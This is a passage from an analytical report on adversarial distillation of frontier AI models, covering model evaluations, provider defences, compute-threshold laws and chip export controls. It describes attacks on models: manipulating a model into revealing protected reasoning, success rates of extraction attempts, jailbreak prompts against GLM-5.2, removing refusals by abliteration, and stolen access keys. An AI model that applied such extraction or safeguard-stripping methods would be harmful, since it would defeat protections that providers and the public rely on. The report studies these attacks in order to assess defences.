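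Olmo 3 supports only part of this argument. Fine-tuning on other models' traces gave it most of its final mathematics score, but its instruction-following score nearly doubled in later stages of training. Copying can therefore account for much of a model's skill in one area and less in another.

Anthropic's September disclosure reports far more exchanges than were public when Lambert wrote, which also weakens the point about small numbers. Some of these exchanges helped with reinforcement learning indirectly. Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments, and Zhipu had it write tasks. Lambert says that finding good prompts, especially ones with well-designed environments, is often the hardest part. An American model could therefore speed up the later stages of training even if the student model never trains on its answers.

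Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and calls the effect of distillation oversold. American companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge argues that Chinese developers could buy such data at home, since China has plenty of experts too, but they prefer a model's answers because those are cheaper and nearly as good.

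Like Lambert, Millidge attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A student model needs to solve some of these problems at the start, since it learns nothing from problems it always fails. Copied answers can get it to that point, but a developer can also have the model try each problem many times, keep the correct solutions and fine-tune on those. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. According to Millidge, the harder obstacles are unreliable automatic grading and a shortage of varied environments, and copied reasoning solves neither.

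R1-Zero is good evidence that a company with a strong base model can train without a teacher model, but weaker evidence that smaller developers can. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to a 32-billion-parameter model, the result was far worse than a model of the same size trained on R1's answers. Millidge also concedes that the alternatives to copying cost more, because they require more compute or paid experts. Copying may therefore be what makes Chinese progress cheap, even if that progress would continue without American models. Epoch AI's figure of a several-fold saving and Millidge's claim that copying is replaceable can both be true, though neither fits easily with the agencies' use of the word "core".

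### Did Claude Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot extracted data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, because the two models came out so close together.

Moonshot had access to Fable 5 for at most the 37 days between the announcements of Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it may have had much less. Bartak (2026) says in *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5*, a software vendor's blog post, that Fable disappeared for 19 days. If that is right, and if Fable returned on 1 July, the date a Moonshot employee gave for its release, Moonshot had only about 18 days of access.

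That would be enough time for fine-tuning. But in Lambert's account, copied answers are most useful before the long reinforcement learning stage, and K3 must have had most of that training by July. Late fine-tuning can also harm a model, as it did with Olmo 3.

K3 could also have reached its overall score without help from Fable. Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. If Moonshot published them on 27 July, as planned, K3 matched the best closed score of 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Moonshot could have learned from models of that level for months. K3 beat Fable in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), so Fable may still have helped in that area. Interconnects concludes that adversarial distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", and credits Moonshot with scaling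 up known methods. Shen reports that other researchers also pointed to K3's technical innovations.

K3's weakness in hacking may be a sign of copying, as The Decoder suggests. Anthropic's filters block many answers about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few of these to learn from. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to TechInformed, but it reached the final step, running code of its own choice, in none of 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models, tested with their providers' filters switched off, reached that step in 20 tasks on average.

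GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation. Anthropic accuses its developer of distilling Claude too, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is only about four months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the leaders in hacking than overall. Anthropic also claims that distillation passes on hacking ability even when the exchanges contain little about hacking, which counts against this explanation as well.

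The agencies and Lambert may both be right, because Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers and used them to train K3 without making K3 much better. On the public evidence, Lambert's view of the effect is more convincing. Fable is more likely to have influenced K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot had four months after Fable's return to use its answers. K3.1 Pro was also closer to the leaders at release than K3 had been, but Moonshot could also have used those months for its own research.

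### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with and without the copied answers, and then giving both versions the same reinforcement learning. Comparing them before reinforcement learning would not be enough, because Lambert and Millidge expect it to remove much of the difference. A third version, trained on answers from an open-weight teacher, would show whether the copier needed a closed American model.

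Moonshot or Alibaba could run this test most accurately, but neither has much reason to publish the result. Anthropic could approximate it by training a published base model on its records of the exchanges it attributes to each company. Anthropic's version would miss any transcripts the companies bought elsewhere, and it would not measure the value of Claude's help with writing software or designing environments.

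A cheaper test would be to watch the followers' lag after American companies cut off access. It should grow over the next few releases if copying is the core of their strategy, and barely change if Millidge is right. Any effect would take months to appear, because developers could keep using the answers they had already collected. Other things would also change at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months, but cites export controls as well as a crackdown on distillation, so it would be hard to tell which was responsible.

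Comparing companies has a similar problem. Amazon has plenty of chips and is not among the six companies in the agencies' advisory, yet its model Ergo is about three months further behind than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. That could mean that copying gives Moonshot a large advantage, or that Moonshot is better at training models.

### Safeguards on the followers' models

A capable follower is a greater danger if it helps anyone who asks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. It refused most of these requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set, which involve the same skills without a stated criminal purpose.

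GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether its answers were correct.

Other followers refuse harmful requests less often. Just Security reports that a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking or online fraud. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) quotes results from the joint British and American tests, in which K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

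These differences suggest that a follower's safeguards depend a good deal on its developer. They don't show whether distillation passes on a teacher's refusals, because CAISI had no version of GLM-5.2 trained without Claude's answers. GLM-5.2 might have learned its refusals from Claude, Zhipu's own training, or both.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as any user can, so its results show only what the model itself refuses. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, for example by altering the weights with a method called abliteration.

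A model that lags the leaders can still pose a security risk. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which is six to seven months behind the leaders in hacking, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

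## How well access controls stop copying

To counter copying, a provider can turn away suspicious customers, block suspicious requests, withhold part of the answer, mark its text so that it can recognise a copy later, or sell its strongest model only to selected customers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. No single measure has to be perfect, because a copier needs many answers and each obstacle makes them harder to collect.

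### Checks on customers and accounts

Providers ask new customers for contact and payment details, and some refuse whole regions. Transfer stations get around this with false identities and stolen payment cards. A stolen access key bypasses these checks, because the real customer has already passed them. In a hacking case that Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals stole a victim's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks.

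Providers therefore also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists the signs as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive requests, and subjects that match a developer's training needs. Honest customers can show all of these signs. A firm that uses a model to sort a million complaints sends nearly the same request a million times, and a researcher running a benchmark sends thousands of narrow questions that would also make good training material.

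A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 shows how quickly accounts used for copying can multiply. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a per-account usage limit would not have caught them. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

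OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence of this. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. Anthropic has become faster at closing accounts. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. A ban stops further collection, but the copier keeps whatever it has already collected.

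### Hiding the reasoning

Copiers want reasoning traces more than any other output, so providers put much of their effort into hiding them. Anthropic tested how much hiding them matters by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, a student trained on the complete traces solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%.

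Those 8.6 points are a large difference on this test, but 71.8% is still a good score. 许 does not give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security work, and that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. But Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that students trained on reasoning summaries from commercial frontier models also gained some ability.

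Hidden reasoning can also leak. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue the work in a long conversation. Anthropic's notice to developers explains that its API therefore gives the customer an encrypted copy, which the model can read but the customer can't, to send back with the next message. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators in the July campaign manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning in a form they could see, without breaking the encryption. Johnson reports that OpenAI has fixed the bug, but the company says other AI models have the same weakness.

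Anthropic's answer is a feature called preserved thinking, which ties each encrypted piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer changes the instructions, tools or earlier messages, the API returns an error unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. Older models also cannot read newer models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that, for several models, the API can leave out reasoning from another account that is no longer in good standing. The limits are tighter for the newest models. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that reasoning from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is restricted to the account that produced it or one linked to it.

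OpenAI made a similar change. O'Shei reports that its API drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if a customer edits that message. Classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of text, also check for hidden reasoning in the instructions that the model writes for outside software.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If real attempts succeed at the same rates, a copier now needs about 500 attempts per reasoning trace, up from about two. A million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces, twice as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to notice the failed attempts and close the accounts making them.

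These were also attacks that OpenAI knew about. The July operators used a method that OpenAI called novel, and a test of known attacks can't measure how well a model would resist a new one.

### Anthropic's 90 to 99%

The strongest evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which announced on 12 October 2026 that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The company called this early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

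Preserved thinking is one of three measures behind this result. The second is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. According to 许, it has stopped several new kinds of attack and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which is close to the standard of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons work. The third measure penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

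At that rate, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how common attempts to extract reasoning are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is such an attempt and the classifier catches them all. In a million requests, it would block 100 attempts and up to 1,000 legitimate requests, so most of the blocked requests could be legitimate. If one request in 100 were an attempt, about nine in ten blocks would be correct.

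The 90 to 99% figure has a similar weakness, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers have avoided detection, their tokens are missing from the new total and the real fall is smaller. The measures were also very new. Preserved thinking became the default for accounts created from 31 August, six weeks before the announcement, so copiers had little time to respond. The figure also doesn't cover copying that needs no hidden reasoning, such as training on Claude's ordinary answers or on transcripts that a transfer station has saved from real users.

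Access controls can sharply reduce the data a copier extracts and still leave enough to train a model. Suppose a copier had been extracting 100 billion tokens of reasoning. After a 90% cut it would get 10 billion, more than twice the size of the dataset that DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models. After a 99% cut it would get 1 billion, about 200 times the size of the s1 dataset. The cut should hurt a developer that wants to improve a frontier model across many skills more than one that wants to teach a weaker model a single skill.

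Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. 许 puts the lost usage at trillions of tokens, and at $15 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $15 million. Anthropic admits that the incentives usually favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

### Answers that are hard to learn from

A provider could also alter its answers so that they remain useful to customers but make poor training data. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of this idea. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied one defence at a time to the same stored answers and trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on each set. To compare them, Jiang used a simple ratio:

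distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence ÷ student's score without it

Nine defences and three tests gave 27 ratios, and 26 of them fell between 0.93 and 1.03, where 1 means that the defence had no effect. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not help, and under the heaviest paraphrasing the student's mathematics score rose slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but raised its programming score. A provider that did this would also give its customers wrong answers 30% of the time.

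The exception was removing the working and leaving only the final answer. The student's mathematics score fell to 31.4%, a ratio of 0.46, but its programming score did not fall. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the reasoning behind it. A provider has to give customers the code they buy, so it can't protect programming ability this way.

Both results call for some caution. The student was already a capable assistant, so little of its 67.8% may have come from the teacher, which would have left the defence little learning to block. Training on bare answers may also have taught the student to stop writing out its working, in which case part of the fall was damage to skills it already had. Jiang tested only a copier that trains on every answer exactly as it arrives.

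Allouah and colleagues studied defences that act while the teacher is writing. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how much each possible next word would help a small stand-in for the copier's student, and makes the most helpful words less likely. Allouah and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, product of experts, that mixes the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's:

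released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

The number γ sets the strength of the defence. In the earlier example, the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. With γ at 0.65, a value the researchers used, the released probabilities become about 58%, 21% and 21%. These are closer to the student's own probabilities, so the student has less to learn from them.

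The researchers tested both methods with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different developer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how long the teacher took compared with normal.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Student that does not adapt | Student that adapts | Teacher's time |
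|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Some defences that look strong against an ordinary student model largely fail against one that adapts to them. Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what a determined copier could recover. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered an adapting student's score by only about 5 points, and it lowered the teacher's score by 5 points too. Paying customers would get about 40% more wrong answers and wait nearly three times as long for a response.

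The models and problems in these tests were small, so the exact numbers would not carry over to a frontier provider. The method of testing matters more. According to Allouah and colleagues, *What does it mean to break a distillation defense?* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test should state how many queries the copier can make, how much data it can collect and what the interface reveals. Libon and colleagues found that the verdict on antidistillation sampling can change with these assumptions. The companies' published results count extracted tokens or successful attacks, and neither number measures how capable a student model a copier could still train.

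### Watermarks

A watermark may reveal copying afterwards, but it does not prevent it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups before each word, and the model slightly favours one of them. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words, though readers do not notice them. If each group holds half the vocabulary, ordinary text should contain about 50% favoured words. A share of 52% in a 10,000-word text would be four standard deviations above that, which happens by chance in about one in 30,000 texts.

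A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up a weaker version of the watermark's preference for certain words. The provider could then query a suspected copy and count those words in its answers. This could work even if the copier bought the text from a transfer station and never contacted the provider.

A positive watermark test would show that a model had learned from the provider's text, but not how its developer got that text. People post chatbot answers online, and Gudibande and colleagues collected most of their ChatGPT data from such posts. A watermark would therefore be most useful together with account records. It also can't stop a published open-weight model from spreading, because other people have already downloaded the model by the time the provider can test it.

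### Models for selected customers

A provider can avoid most of these problems by selling a model to only a few organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, and it still restricts later Mythos models. According to its November announcement, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

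Access controls have a good record so far, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes no attempts to copy Mythos and only one to copy Fable, by Zhipu, which failed. However, the report includes only selected cases, and few organisations had access to Mythos, so copiers had few accounts to steal or imitate.

Zhipu still obtained material on hacking despite its failure with Fable. Anthropic says in its October post that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. That would fit CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model than Fable. Strong protection on one model may have limited the quality of the copied material, but Zhipu could still get some from models with weaker protection.

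If Anthropic is right that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from answers on unrelated subjects, selling Fable to everyone weakens the restriction on Mythos. A full restriction would have to cover both models, and Anthropic would lose most of their customers.

### Other teachers and old answers

A copier blocked from one model can still use the best model it can reach and train on its outputs, so access controls deny it at most the difference between the two models. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing its methods. It wants other developers, cloud platforms and companies that run models for customers to adopt similar defences, because otherwise copiers will move to a model with weaker ones. Claude is sold through Anthropic's own API, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even Anthropic's defences have to work across several companies' systems.

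Copiers can use a different teacher model for much of what they do. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly harmless processing of existing data, which many APIs can handle, though one is usually best. Open-weight models are an even easier substitute, because their reasoning is often fully visible and no provider can close the copier's account. The best ones are only months behind the closed models. Access controls therefore mainly protect abilities that only the leading closed models have, and only until an open-weight model catches up.

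New defences also cannot protect answers that copiers already hold. The campaigns that Anthropic counted in September took place before preserved thinking existed, and Anthropic cannot make anyone delete the results. A developer can train its next base model on the same stored answers, and may get more out of them if that model is stronger. As better models are released, the old answers become less useful to a developer that wants to keep up with the frontier, but they lose much less value to someone who wants a particular dangerous ability that the older model already had.

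### The cost to honest customers

Preserved thinking causes the most trouble for developers whose software edits its own history. Programs that run long tasks often shorten old messages to save money or fit within the model's limit. For affected accounts, this now produces an error, and the developer has to rewrite the program or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning. Software that switches between models can also lose the reasoning.

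False alarms matter more in long tasks than in single questions. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests, each independently, a task with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption. The true rate is lower, and false alarms probably concentrate in certain kinds of work, so most developers may never see one while a few see many. People who study how models reason are likely to be among those few, because their questions resemble those of someone trying to copy a model.

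O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning itself, because customers pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone reading it may be able to stop a program before it does something destructive. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable, and a summary preserves some of the warning. But customers can't check what the provider's summary leaves out. Safety researchers outside the company have the same problem with the strongest closed models, though they can read the full reasoning of open-weight ones.

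Access controls can also cause problems for customers with confidential data. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless it expressly agrees to an exception. The records could help it investigate a copying campaign, but a hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that nobody would keep their data. Large customers have a better chance of negotiating an exception than small ones, and more engineers to adapt their software.

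Whether access controls are worth these drawbacks depends on how much copied models gain from the original model's answers. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. The case for burdening every customer is weak for ordinary coding help, which a copier could get from an open-weight model. It is much stronger for reasoning about cyberattacks or biology when only one or two closed models can do it well.

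## What the laws count, and what governments have done about copying

Companies set most access controls and can change them quickly. Laws change more slowly, and most laws that cover frontier AI use training compute to decide who has duties. The 32-billion-parameter student from the cost calculation is a good test case for these laws. Its base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and one pass of fine-tuning on the teacher's answers took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

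### One student under each law

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

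The EU total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek's R1 needed about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write the student's 4.3 billion tokens of training data. That adds little to the student's total, even if R1 wrote several drafts of each answer. Training R1 took far more compute, but the Act's list does not mention the training of a teacher. The list only gives examples, so regulators might count the compute used to train a teacher if a company trained it just to produce a student. It would be much harder to argue for counting the compute a rival used to train its own model.

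The student therefore reaches 35% of the threshold for systemic risk. Its base model is well above 10^23 FLOP, so Alibaba has some lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Alibaba released the model before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, a third is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 1,500 times what the fine-tuning took.

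California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as does California's law. Neither state counts the compute that went into the teacher model.

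Both states also have a revenue test. A company with a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Alibaba's revenue is well above $500 million, but the student reaches only 3.5% of the compute threshold, so Alibaba would not have duties for this model either.

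| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Student's total compared with the threshold | Teacher's training counted? | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 35 times | not listed | none |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | 35% | not listed | none |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 3.5% | no | $500 million, for extra duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | 3.5% | no | $500 million, for extra duties |

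Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If Illinois counts compute the way California and New York do, its law doesn't cover the student model either.

The student would fall outside these laws even without the copying, because its base model was already far below the thresholds for frontier duties. Fine-tuning on the copied answers improved the student a great deal but added only 0.02% to its total training compute, so almost none of that improvement counts under the laws.

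New York's text is ambiguous in a different case. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it on a rival's answers. The result is a "frontier model", because the original run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the small firm used only a tiny fraction of it. Its lawyers could argue that the model is covered but the firm has no duties.

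### The clause New York removed

New York's legislature originally tried to cover distilled models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model could qualify as a frontier model if its developer either trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

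Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped both the clause and the $100 million cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the law no longer covers models just because they are distilled. A distilled model can still be covered if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

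Even the original clause would not have covered the student model. Fine-tuning it cost a few thousand dollars, and including the full cost of the base model brings the total to about $4.9 million, just under the limit. The teacher, R1, was not a frontier model under the law either, since Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

A larger copy might have come closer to being covered. At the same price per operation, Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 comes to about $8 million, which is over the limit. But the teacher's training would also have had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10^25. The developer would also have had to spend more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The definition covered only supervised learning, so a copier who used the teacher only to grade a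 student's attempts could have argued that the clause did not apply.

The clause would have been easiest to enforce against a company that distilled its own frontier model. Regulators could ask that company which model was the teacher and how much compute it took, but a foreign copier would have a strong incentive to deny having used a teacher.

### A first filter for the frontier

Defenders of compute thresholds do not expect them to catch every capable model. In a 2024 paper, Heim and Koessler described training compute as an initial filter for models that deserve closer examination. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training it, and a regulator can check the number without running the model.

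On this view, the student model matters less because it arrives later. A new dangerous ability should appear first in a leading developer's model, where tests can find it, and governments then have some months to prepare before followers catch up. A threshold set at the frontier could still give governments that early warning even if every follower copied the leaders.

The warning helps only if someone acts on it. If a company tests its own model for hacking ability and adds filters, those filters don't protect anyone from a copy that lacks them. A compute threshold may also miss leading models. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI trained one of the leading models of 2025 with less computing power than the American threshold, and didn't need to copy another model to do it.

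### Other triggers

Regulators could count the teacher's training compute along with the student's. The table adds the whole of it, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Teacher | Student and teacher together (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with the states' 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 75% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7 times | 70% |

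With GPT-5 as its teacher, the student would be above the European threshold but still below the American ones, so even this broad way of counting would bring it under only the European frontier rules.

The same method would also cover too many models. If a university group trained a small model on 1,000 of GPT-5's answers, all of GPT-5's compute would count toward that model, although it might be good only at school mathematics. New base models also learn from chatbot answers that people have posted online, and developers can't trace all of these answers. The law would need a rule for how much of the teacher's compute to count, and no natural one exists. The number of copied tokens is a poor guide, because 1,000 well-chosen examples can improve a model as much as tens of thousands of others.

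A capability trigger would impose duties on any model that passes certain tests, whatever its training compute. It deals with copying most directly, because it depends on what a student model can do, such as break into computer systems, and not on how the model learned to do it. The EU already has part of this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include its benchmark results and number of users.

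But someone has to run the tests, and many of the thousands of people who publish fine-tuned models could not afford a serious evaluation of hacking or biology skills. Tests also come after training, when an open-weight developer may already have released the model. A regulator could require full tests only from developers above some size and examine other models when early results look worrying, but dangerous copies from small developers would then reach the public before anyone had tested them.

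Duties could also apply to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments identify frontier developers by features such as their spending on AI research. Under their proposal, a company could not avoid the duties by splitting its work into several training runs or by distilling a large model into a small one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York moved partly in this direction by replacing the compute-spending test for large developers with a revenue test. But a company still has duties only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

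Company-level duties suit a firm like Alibaba, which is rich, easy to identify and responsible for many models, but they would miss a small group that copies one dangerous skill. An American state may also struggle to enforce them against a company whose only activity is publishing weights from abroad. MultiState notes that the RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Someone in New York can run a downloaded model even if its developer has no office or assets there.

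Company-level duties combined with capability tests would cover more of the danger than a compute threshold alone. For groups too small for either, governments would have to rely on other protections, since they can't know about every fine-tuning run.

### Whether copying defeats chip controls

Chip export controls are meant to preserve America's lead in compute. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. That lead matters less if a Chinese developer can get part of the benefit of American chips by buying a model's answers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports sanctions against copiers, calls this a loophole in the controls.

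A former Alibaba engineer gave Reuters a more practical account, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The engineer explains that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's expensive answer to a hard question, then keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

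The opposing argument is that copying makes chips more important, because a copier still needs them for most of its training and for serving customers. Reuters concludes in its investigation that distillation cannot eliminate the need for advanced computing power. If American companies also made copying harder, Chinese developers would have to do more of the work on their own chips, and a chip shortage would hurt them more.

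A rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 put both arguments to a practical test. It covers AI chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not import. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diverted chips. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a licence.

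The effects may be large. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation and thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

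These accounts come from people whom Reuters did not name, and neither company has confirmed them. A developer that is behind schedule may also prefer to blame the US government. But if the accounts are accurate, neither copied answers nor domestic chips can fully replace the overseas computing power. The accounts also suggest that American companies' defences had started to work before the chip rule took effect on 19 November.

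Zhipu kept releasing models, however. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three to four times as large. Chip shortages can slow a developer, but they can also push it to use its chips better.

How far copying can offset chip controls also depends on the size of the compute gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects the ratio of computing power in the United States to that available to Chinese firms, under two policies.

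| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China remote access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict limits on chips and remote access | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

According to Epoch AI, distillation reduces the compute a company needs severalfold. That could make up for a three- to fivefold gap in computing power, but not a 12- or 17-fold one. The comparison is rough because Rhodium Group counts whole countries' computing power, while Epoch AI looks at what individual companies need. It suggests that distillation would offset weak controls more than strict ones, and that strict controls could still leave copiers behind.

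American policy on chip exports has wavered. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began deciding case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. In May, the department reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Quartz (2026). Rhodium Group expects a muddled path between its two scenarios.

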